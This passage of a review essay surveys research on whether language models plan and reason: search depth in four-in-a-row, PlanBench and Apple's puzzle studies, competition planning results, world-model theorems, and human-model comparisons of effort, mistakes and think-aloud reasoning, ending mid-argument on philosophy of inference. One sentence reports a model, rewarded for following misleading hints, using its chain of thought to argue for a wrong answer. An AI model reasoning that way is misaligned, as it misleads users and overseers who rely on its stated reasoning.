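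The gap in depth between models and people is harder to interpret because their trees were obtained differently. Chen and colleagues read the models' trees from text, which leaves out anything the network worked out without writing it down. The trees for people are estimated from their moves, so they include silent thought, but the estimates depend on assumptions about when people stop searching. Even with everything about the chosen move deleted from the text, the models picked the same move 40 to 68% of the time, so they could often find it without that text.

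The finding about breadth rests on only 14 entrants, and breadth and depth tended to rise together among them, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from depth. It also leaves out the strongest models of the time. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all played in the tournament, but their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The finding comes from a single game, four-in-a-row, and may not extend to tasks like Countdown, where a model has to check the end of each line it explores to tell whether it has reached the target.

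Even if the conclusion is right for four-in-a-row, models playing the game still plan in a limited sense, because a one-ply search passes the four tests.

Ignoring deeper lines might also be sensible, because a model that predicts each ply correctly 80% of the time gets a whole four-ply line right only 41% of the time, and a value based on the wrong position can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. Another is that a transformer's attention can't pass values back through a tree spread over a long text. The model that Schultz and colleagues trained is evidence against this being a limit of transformers in general, because it wrote out minimax searches and played better as a result. Before learning to search, it could also predict the next chess position correctly at least 99.6% of the time, so the positions in its deeper lines were likely to be correct.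 One could test the first explanation by giving a chatbot an accurate board after each move in the lines it generates, then checking whether the later positions begin to affect its choice.

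## What success on planning problems shows

The simplest argument that language models plan is that they solve planning problems they have never seen, and that solving such problems requires planning. This argument doesn't require looking inside the models.

Until about 2024, critics mostly denied that large language models could solve planning problems, and the results supported them. The strongest models now match the best classical planners on some competition problems, so the argument depends on whether solving those problems requires planning, and many can be solved without it.

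### A delivery as a formal problem

Planning researchers usually write problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits each problem into two files. The domain file defines the actions, and the task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give the example of a truck that has to take a package from Paris to London. Three actions are enough:

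| Action | Possible only if | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | truck and package are in the same city | package is in the truck | package is in that city |
| Drive | truck is in a city with a road to the next | truck is in the next city | truck is in the first city |
| Unload | package is in the truck | package is in the truck's city | package is in the truck |

Suppose the truck and the package both start in Paris. To check a proposed plan, a program goes through it one action at a time, confirming that each action is possible and updating a list of what is true. It then checks whether the final list includes the goal. The plan "load, drive, unload" passes, but "drive, load, unload" fails at the second action because the truck is already in London and the package is still in Paris.

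The checker accepts any valid plan, however the solver found it, so it reliably tests whether a model has solved the problem. It gives no information about how the model did so.

Formal descriptions also make it easy to disguise a problem. If a researcher replaces "truck", "drive" and every other name with a random string, a classical planner does just as well, because it uses only the rules. A solver that relied on knowing how deliveries usually go would do much worse.

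### The case that models can't plan

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built *PlanBench*, a set of tests from two standard planning domains, Blocksworld and a delivery problem called Logistics. They were concerned that everyday tasks can't distinguish planning from recall. For instance, a model asked to plan a wedding can produce something sensible from the many wedding plans it has read, and nobody carries out the plan to see whether it works.

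Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each. It solved 210. When they renamed the actions, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", it solved one. When they used random strings as the names, it solved none. They also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 found a valid plan. Those people worked with the ordinary names, so the comparison doesn't show how much renaming the actions would have hurt their performance.

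Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) state their general conclusion in the title of their paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They divide planning into two parts: knowing what actions exist and what they usually achieve, and assembling actions into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. They argue that language models are good at the first because they are trained on so much text, and that they fake the second by approximate retrieval. They also point out that a model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, which a system that reasons from principles should not do.

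That last argument is weaker for a model that writes a long chain of thought, because it can use more tokens on a harder problem. The same research group tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, within a week of its release. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that it solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. In response, the group made a real concession and reclassified the model from "approximate retrieval" to "approximate reasoning".

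o1-preview still did badly on longer problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and took at least 20 steps. The researchers also made 100 small problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to the goal. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan, which was necessarily wrong, for 54.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known critique is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), who tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

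The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. They also began to write less as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, though they had plenty of tokens left. On the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the full algorithm.

Lawsen (2025) soon raised two objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. The first is that the study marked models wrong on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This can't be done with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The second objection is that models sometimes stop listing moves to keep the answer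 short. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves, several models usually wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point about River Crossing and dropped the larger cases, but noted that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also answered the objection about length well. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and a model cutting its answer short to save space would have stopped there instead of making an illegal move.

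Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which avoids long answers, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. It solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

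The river-crossing puzzle is easier with a hundred pairs and a boat for four people than with five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. This plan takes 197 crossings, but after the first few the solver only repeats the same steps. With five pairs and a boat for three, most sequences of crossings lead to a forbidden combination, and the solver has to find one of the few that don't.

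The Tower of Hanoi also has a fixed method, and a model that fails when given the method in its prompt has failed to carry it out. That is a serious weakness, but it isn't a failure to plan, if planning means comparing where actions lead. The dispute over Apple's study was therefore mostly about how reliably models follow long procedures. It also soon became dated, and Quanta Magazine contrasts the reported collapse with the gold medals that reasoning models won at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon afterwards.

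### Level with the competition winners

Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder test. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with five in the PlanBench set. Each model got one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan.

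GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best of the classical planners, Scorpion Maidu, which was a winner of the 2023 competition. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 34 | 31 | 29 |
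| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile: paint a floor in a pattern | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto targets | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Total | 245 | 231 | 234 |

The planners had 30 minutes and one processor core per problem, while the models ran on large clusters of specialised chips. This difference in computing power matters to anyone choosing a planner, but it is not relevant to whether models can solve the problems.

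The results with random names matter more because they answer the main objection from 2023. GPT-5 still depended on the names to some extent, and its total fell from 205 problems to 152, while Gemini's fell by only 14. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the rules alone, but it never identified the other four domains. Its total fell by seven problems in each group of four, so recognition can't be what kept its score up.

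So models do solve new planning problems, at least when the prompt gives the complete rules and any valid plan will do.

### Solving a planning problem by recipe

Both conditions make it easier to succeed without planning. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's written reasoning and found that in Blocksworld it often puts every block on the table, then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. Stechly and colleagues had included this general method in one of their prompts for GPT-4. No block needs more than four actions (unstack, put down, pick up, stack), so 477 blocks take at most 1,908 actions. The method requires keeping track of where the blocks are, but never comparing two possible moves.

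The recipe is a policy that adapts to a new goal without evaluating any outcomes. It wastes moves, for example by taking apart a stack that was already right. It would often fail if the task were to find the shortest plan. Lawsen notes that this task is NP-hard in Blocksworld, which means that no known method stays fast as the problems grow. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test whether models can find the shortest plan, and they say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it.

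Gemini's other big successes were also in repetitive domains. In Spanner, an agent can simply pick up every spanner on its way to the gate. In Childsnack, it makes and serves one sandwich after another while keeping track of allergies.

Separate evidence suggests that most of these domains have some regularity a planner can exploit. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) describes planners that learned how to search in each domain. They solved all 90 test problems in each of nine competition domains, including seven of the eight that Corrêa and colleagues used. In the eighth, Sokoban, they solved fewer than half. A box pushed into a corner in Sokoban can never come out, so one careless push may ruin a solution many moves later, and no known simple rule avoids this.

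Gemini trailed Scorpion Maidu in Sokoban, as one would expect if it relied on recipes. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in other reasoning models. It uses a simplified puzzle that mainly tests the ability to think many moves ahead, and performance fell steadily once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Giving the models planning tools helped only modestly.

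But Gemini also trailed on some problems that have a recipe. One was Miconic, where carrying passengers in the lift one at a time always works. It fell furthest behind Scorpion Maidu in Rovers, which the learned planners solved completely. The length of the plans may explain this. The longest plan that a standard planner found was 1,438 steps in Miconic and 1,194 in Rovers, compared with 21 in Spanner. A model that makes a mistake once every few hundred steps will fail on long problems, whether it follows a good recipe or searches well.

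Gemini solved 15 Sokoban problems and 34 in Blocksworld. The Sokoban solutions may be better evidence of planning, because it is hard to see how a recipe would have produced them. Some of the solved Sokoban problems were probably small, since the set includes puzzles with a single box. Models trained on Countdown can write out a search in their chain of thought, and Gemini may have done the same for Sokoban.

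Planning can also produce a recipe. Someone who has never seen Blocksworld might work out that clearing the table first makes everything else easy, and then follow that rule without further thought. Gemini probably didn't have to work this out, because the strategy is well known and it often recognised the domain. In Childsnack with random names, it never recognised the domain but still solved 40 of 45 problems. It must have got a workable approach from the rules, whether by considering what the actions lead to or by noticing a resemblance to something it had read.

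One could test whether a model depends on a recipe by adding a rule that breaks it. If the table had room for only three stacks, for example, putting every block on the table would be impossible, though many of the problems would still have solutions. A classical planner would adjust as soon as the domain file included the new rule. A model that plans should adjust too, perhaps with some loss, while a model that has only the recipe would write invalid plans. Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't be enough, because models can write out lines of play and then ignore them, as Chen and colleagues found in four-in-a-row.

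### Next steps and distant possibilities

Another approach is to test the parts of planning separately. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,040 questions of eight types about formal planning problems. Some types concern the next step, which in the delivery example would include which actions are possible now and what is true after the truck drives to London. Others concern everything that could happen, such as whether the package can reach Rome at all, or which facts have to be true at some point in every successful plan, such as the package being in the truck.

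They analysed the answers with a method from educational testing, which estimates the abilities behind a set of exam results. The version that fitted best, allowing for its complexity, had two abilities:

$$p=\sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2-b_2),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are its two abilities, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are how much of each the question demands. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the second term is 0.2, the model will be right at most 20% of the time, however strong its first ability is.

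The first ability, which mostly covers questions about the next step, grew with model size and written reasoning, but the second, which mostly covers questions about what is reachable, hardly changed. Letting models keep files of the states they had visited and the dead ends they had found didn't help either.

Following a recipe takes mainly the first ability, and searching for a plan takes both. If the same were true of Gemini 3.1 Pro, careful step-by-step execution with little search could explain its record in the competition domains. But Huang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 27 billion weights, and they accept that larger ones may differ. Some of the flatness could also come from questions that were too hard for all the models. On the hardest type, which asks about actions that can or can't ever become possible, average accuracy was about 3%, which is too low to show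 which models are improving.

Huang and colleagues also tried to show what the second ability consists of. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the reachable states, its accuracy on questions about whether a state is reachable rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When it had to produce the list by writing a program, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. So on these questions the model is better at using a list than at making one. The list did not help with questions about facts that every plan must pass through (53.8% without it, 52.3% with it), and it raised accuracy on the hardest type of question only from 6.9% to 10.0%. The division into two abilities looks sound for these models, but the researchers' name for the second one, "structural enumeration", goes a little beyond what the experiment supports.

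### Knowing the world and planning with it

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. If language models become that capable, they must have world models, but that alone would not show that they plan.

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules, and some way to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state. Given a goal, which may be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues show that one can then work out, from the agent's choices alone, the probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to another. The estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

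$$|\hat{P}-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an event has a probability of one half, an agent that always does as well as possible on goals with 51 subgoals gives an estimate within 0.1 of that probability. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best agent, the error can reach 0.14. Goal length therefore matters a lot, and even a mediocre agent that can handle long goals has to know its environment well.

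The proof works by offering the agent either-or choices. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. A researcher could ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times and achieve either of two goals, having the door open at most 30 times or having it open more than 30 times. A capable agent goes for the likelier goal. By changing the number 30 and seeing where the agent switches goals, the researcher can estimate how often the lever works without looking inside the agent.

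Agents that are good only at goals they can reach with their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices give no information about the probabilities, so the agent may not need a world model.

The theorem's assumptions are strict, but the result seems fairly robust. In a small simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments the agent can only partly observe.

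Even so, the theorem doesn't show that the agent plans. A table with a separate entry for every situation and goal, copied from a perfect planner, would meet all the conditions, so one could recover an accurate world model from it by asking enough either-or questions. But the table never predicts or evaluates anything. It contains information about the world because a planner used that information to fill in the entries. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

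In the competition problems, the prompt gives Gemini a world model in the form of a domain file that states what every action does. Gemini has to read these rules and apply them correctly, and its valid plans of several hundred steps show that it often can. Whether it also uses the rules to compare possible actions depends on what causes its choices, both inside the model and in the text it writes. One could test this halfway through a Sokoban problem by changing what Gemini has written about where an action leads and seeing whether it then chooses a different push.

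## Where models and people reason alike and where they differ

A valid plan or correct answer doesn't show how a model or person reached it, so researchers also compare which problems take the most work, which mistakes come up, and the reasoning that models write down and people say aloud. A similarity in any of these can have several causes. In particular, models learned from human writing, so their text would probably look human whatever procedure they followed.

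### Effort

In 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven kinds. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed the people but counted tokens for the models, because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on the problem. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens. ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid, took the most of both.

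Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlations for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 between problems of the same kind, and that the correlation between the seven kinds was 0.97. The 0.97 is based on only seven averages, and any solver would probably take longer on ARC puzzles than on sums. The correlations within each kind are better evidence because they compare similar problems, such as one sum with another, but they range from 0.34 to 0.89, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025).

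Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that models and people use the same procedure. Someone adding on an abacus and someone adding on paper both take longer over three numbers than over two. De Varda and colleagues accept this point, replying to critics that the match is not at the level of the algorithm.

Different procedures make different problems hard, so comparing which problems take more work can reveal a little more about the method used. People take longer over sums that involve carrying when the numbers are in digits, but not reliably longer when they are in words. Hu and Wang found that GPT-OSS-120B also wrote more when a sum in digits involved carrying, and that their two models together showed no reliable difference for sums in words. Carrying is an extra step when adding by columns, but the method inside Claude 3.5 Haiku has no such step. The written work of GPT-OSS may therefore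 follow the column method taught in school, perhaps because the model learned from texts that explain it.

Hu and Wang also ran the models at low, medium and high effort and found that the match with people stayed the same, so they conclude that it is robust. But the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote when solving arithmetic problems, so for those problems the experiment is a weak test of whether effort affects the match.

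Thinking effort in models and people matches in some studies but not others. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found this match in a task about choosing the better explanation, even after controlling for question length, which by itself correlated at 0.67 with people's response times. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 made-up words and found no general match, although one model, o4-mini, showed a tendency in the same direction as people.

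A model can also match people while wasting a lot of effort, because a correlation ignores the total amount of work. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens for 2 + 2 and 400 for 36 + 59. It ranks the two sums as a person would, but few people need to deliberate about 2 + 2. Critics of the MIT study found that GPT-OSS-120B did write at length about 2 + 2. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), a model that skipped its written reasoning and made several attempts at each proof solved 36.4% of one set of problems. With full reasoning and one attempt, it solved 34.8% and used about four times as many tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher effort settings on newer models, including GPT-5.5, often added reasoning for only small gains in accuracy.

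Models and people also differ in when they stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the data from the MIT study and compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle. People's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones. Models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, and contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful texts of the same length. Some people seem to give up early, while models seem to keep writing when they are making no progress.

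The evidence for this difference is strongest for ARC. Results on a set of intuitive reasoning problems were in the same direction, but on a third set the direction of the models' result depended on the analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors. The successes and failures on each puzzle also came from different people. Careful people may both take longer and succeed more often, so the result doesn't show that someone who gave up would have solved the puzzle by continuing.

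### Shared and unshared mistakes

Mistakes can reveal more about a procedure than right answers do, because different procedures often reach the same right answer but are less likely to produce the same unusual error.

People make a well-known mistake in the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to choose the cards that could break it. The right choice is A and 7, but most people leave out the 7. They do better when the rule is familiar, such as that anyone drinking beer must be an adult.

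Lampinen and colleagues, in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that three older models, Chinchilla, PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, also did better with realistic rules. The cause could be different in models, since such rules may be more common in their training text, but this can't be the whole explanation because some models did better with rules about made-up nouns than with arbitrary rules.

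Familiar content still helps some recent models. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, random names made planning problems clearly harder for GPT-5 but only slightly harder for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests that the effect of familiar content is shrinking, though the evidence is indirect because planning is a different task from checking a rule.

Another human mistake appeared and then mostly disappeared as models improved. If a colony doubles in size every day and reaches its full size on day 60, many people halve the number and say it was half that size on day 30, though the answer is day 59. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* tested models of different ages on 150 trick questions of this type. The earliest models mostly gave nonsensical answers, later ones made the same mistakes as people, and ChatGPT mostly avoided them.

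Models also make mistakes that people presumably don't. GPT-4 miscounted letters more often when the right answer was a less common number, and GPT-5 was worse at adding numbers when their number of digits wasn't a multiple of three. The GPT-5 result shows that such mistakes persisted at least into 2025, though the GPT-4 result doesn't show whether current models still favour common answers.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people on sentences containing "if", in four languages. In one item, Mary said that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50, but he hasn't mowed it. Asked whether he got €50, people said no about 88% of the time. In another, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, but he isn't hungry. Asked whether there is pizza, people said yes about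 57% of the time. Strictly, neither sentence settles the question, because an "if" sentence doesn't specify what happens when its condition is false.

Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, mostly followed this strict reading. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if". One of them, Llama 3.3, gave the expected answer to 97% of questions like the one about the lawn but only 17% of those like the one about pizza. People didn't follow a single rule. Since 88% and 57% add up to more than 100%, many of them must have read the two kinds of sentence differently.

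Morosi and colleagues scored the strict reading as an error, though a logician would accept it, so their study is better evidence that models differ from people than that models reason badly. The difference persists in models trained to reason, which gave the expected answer 64.8% of the time across the whole test, compared with 63.8% for ordinary models.

Reasoning does help with another human weakness, being swayed by how options are presented. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested nudges such as marking one option as the default. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges, though not immune, but it was expensive. When a default was present, running GPT-5 at even low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as at the minimal setting.

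### Thinking aloud on the same problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of the reasoning itself in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They wrote 30 problems that require no special knowledge, ranging from word problems with one right answer to open-ended case studies. People solved them while thinking aloud, producing 1,346 transcripts, and 15 open-weight models solved each problem once. GPT-4.1 then marked where each text showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting a goal or checking a step.

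Every element found in people's reasoning also appeared in the models' texts. After adjusting for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' texts. People more often considered their circumstances and their own limits. In one problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer messages. A participant explained why this hurt and said that timely texting mattered to them. A model reached the same diagnosis in more than twice as many words, by "breaking down the situation the user described".

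The two groups differed more when they failed. The table gives average scores from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), adjusted for length.

| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Working forwards from known facts | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Checking a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
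| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

People who got a problem wrong tended to lose track of their reasoning, and some said they weren't good at this type of problem. Models' wrong answers usually followed coherent text that contained much less checking. People considered their goals and limits slightly more on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, while models considered theirs less on open-ended problems. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work by training on problems with checkable answers.

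Some of these differences may reflect skill rather than a different way of reasoning. Judging by the averages, people solved a little under 40% of the problems and the models about 80%, so many of the human transcripts come from people who failed to solve the problem. People also leave practised steps unsaid, which would make some elements of their reasoning look rarer than they are. Six of the 15 models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they learned to reason by imitating its output, so they may not represent models trained by reinforcement learning.

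Li and colleagues also tried to change how the models reason by extracting the order of steps typical of successful texts and adding it to the prompt as instructions. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify the conflicting positions, list ways to resolve the conflict, and follow each one to its consequences. The five strongest models gained 18.8 points on dilemmas, which suggests that they had the ability but didn't use it unprompted. However, another language model graded the answers by comparing them with those of a third model, and it may have scored orderly answers higher.

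Other studies apply theories of human problem-solving to models' text alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, used categories that Alan Schoenfeld developed from recordings of students doing mathematics aloud. They labelled 3,087 sentences by DeepSeek-R1 as reading, planning, verifying and so on, and found, for instance, that carrying out a step tends to follow planning it. Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, used a scheme from education and found that most of seven models moved from remembering and understanding to applying and then evaluating. Neither study labelled human solutions for comparison. Both orders resemble human reasoning, but almost any sensible way of solving a problem starts with reading it and ends with checking the answer.

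Models are bad at imitating people thinking aloud. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) took 630 remarks by ten students working on chemistry problems, gave GPT-4.1 what a student had just said, and had it continue as a novice would. After a remark as short as "Two atoms", it offered to lay the problem out step by step and then worked through the solution. Its continuations were longer than the students' and stuck more closely to what came before, especially when the prompt included more about the problem. GPT-4.1 also overestimated how well the students would do. It put their average chance of success at 69%, or 83% with the extra information, but they got only about 36% of steps right.

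Borchers and colleagues suggest that the model learned from polished solutions, which leave out hesitation and frustration. They used a deliberately simple prompt, and a more detailed one might have produced a more realistic novice. Their experiment also tests how well a model plays a student, which may not resemble how it solves problems when it isn't playing a role.

### Fast and slow answers

People often apply dual-process theory to models, equating the models' immediate answers with System 1 and their chains of thought with System 2. *Reasoning in machine vision by learning fast and slow thinking*, for example, likens System 2 to a machine's ability to do better on a problem by using more computation.

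The comparison works best for speed. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* reports a test with questions about surgery in which GPT-4o typically answered in 0.2 seconds and the reasoning model o3 in 2.1 seconds. But a model takes longer whenever it writes more, so an ordinary model is also slow when it copies out a long document, which takes no deliberation.

Chain-of-thought reasoning is less like System 2 when it comes to effort. System 2 thinking is tiring, and people avoid it when they can. A chain of thought costs the user money, but the model has no comparable reason to stop, and models write at length about sums that people answer from memory. Developers can penalise long texts in training, but the model would then be brief out of learned habit, which is closer to System 1.

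System 2 is also supposed to take control when a quick answer looks wrong. By choosing a model or an effort setting, the user often decides in advance whether a model will produce any written reasoning. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, labelled 277,534 steps of models' reasoning and found that most of the models' checks on their own answers were shallow. In 62 cases where a model had failed to correct itself, they prompted it to reflect more fully, and it succeeded in 43. So a model can often correct itself as System 2 is meant to, but it may need to be prompted.

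The comparison only partly holds for errors. It predicts that immediate answers will show human biases and that chains of thought will remove them. More reasoning did make the strongest models harder to nudge. But reasoning models were no closer than other models to people in how they interpreted "if", and when Anthropic rewarded a model for following misleading hints, the model often used its chain of thought to argue for the wrong answer. Immediate answers are also often right, as they were for DeepSeek-R1 on easier questions and for many of the people who solved the bat-and-ball puzzle.

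Calling a chain of thought System 2 therefore adds little beyond saying that it is longer. Chen, Wu and colleagues similarly consider the distinction between the two systems too coarse to describe what happens in a long chain of thought, where "reflection" may mean anything from rereading a result to changing strategy.

### Learning from human writing

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that models pick up remarks such as "aha" from human text. If so, most of the evidence that models reason like people based on the form of their reasoning is weak, including the finding that models show nearly every element of human thought. The same problem affects mistakes that models share with people, because people write down their mistakes and models can learn them from that text.

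The match in effort is harder to dismiss in this way, because training text doesn't include response times. People do write longer solutions to harder problems, though, and a model could pick that up. Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment that helps to test whether learning from human-looking text is enough to produce the match. If it were, models distilled from a reasoning model should show it too, since they learned to write the same kind of text. They kept the style, but their average correlation with people's response times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they had learned from. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed something that imitation didn't fully pass on, possibly by rewarding a model for writing more where that leads to the right answer. The correlation may also be lower just because the distilled models are worse at the problems.

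Differences between models and people are not necessarily safer evidence about how models reason than similarities are, because training on human text can produce both. Most of that text is finished writing, and people tidy up their reasoning before they publish it. A model that stays coherent while going wrong, or that never mentions being stuck, may have learned this from textbooks. Comparing models with people thinking aloud is therefore partly comparing writing with speech. Having people write out their reasoning for readers who expect a full explanation would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

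Li and colleagues propose a test that depends less on style. It changes the result of a single checking step to see whether the answer changes too. People can't be tested in exactly this way, because nobody can edit a thought and rerun the person from that point. But an experimenter could let people check their work with a calculator that sometimes gives a wrong result, and compare how often people and models revise a correct answer because of a wrong check.

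## Whether what models do counts as inference

Someone who remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet is making an inference, whereas someone who hears "salt" and thinks of pepper is only associating two things that have often occurred together. Language models learn which words tend to follow which, which suggests that they may only associate. Whether they do depends partly on what makes a step in thought an inference, and philosophers disagree about that.

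### Three accounts of inference

The rain example comes from the philosopher Paul Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012). A man wakes up and recalls that it rained. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. On Boghossian's account, this is an inference only if the man takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. If the memory of rain had merely triggered the belief, as a smell can trigger a memory, he would have the same belief without having inferred it.

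This requirement may be too strict. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people gain by inference. Boghossian later observed that even in the rain example, the man reaches the conclusion so quickly that he doesn't seem to have a separate thought about what supports it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) propose in *Inferential Transitions* that an inference is a step between thoughts with a sentence-like structure, produced by a formal rule built into the mind. A rule is formal if it works regardless of the topic. Modus ponens, for example, goes from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", whatever p and q are. A mind with a built-in step from "it's raining" to "the streets are wet" would be following a rule but not inferring, because that rule works only for rain.

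On this account, people can infer without noticing. Suppose you are so absorbed in a book that you don't consciously hear the front door open, but you then believe that your roommate is home. You have unconsciously used the fact that your landlord, who is usually the one opening the door, is abroad. Association should have made you think of the landlord instead. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made "q" easier to process. Flashing "q" did not make "p" easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both.

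Cameron Buckner rejects a sharp line between inference and association. On his account, an inference is a flexible judgement that the present case resembles earlier ones. Lions usually avoid giraffes, which can kick them to death, but in his example a group of lions has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness who recognises such a situation infers that she can attack, without needing language or a formal rule. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* likewise proposes a continuum from mere causation to conscious inference in words.

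### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that models don't think at all, which would mean that they don't infer either. Their argument has two premises:

1. If a model thinks, it is rational.
2. If a model thinks, it is not rational.

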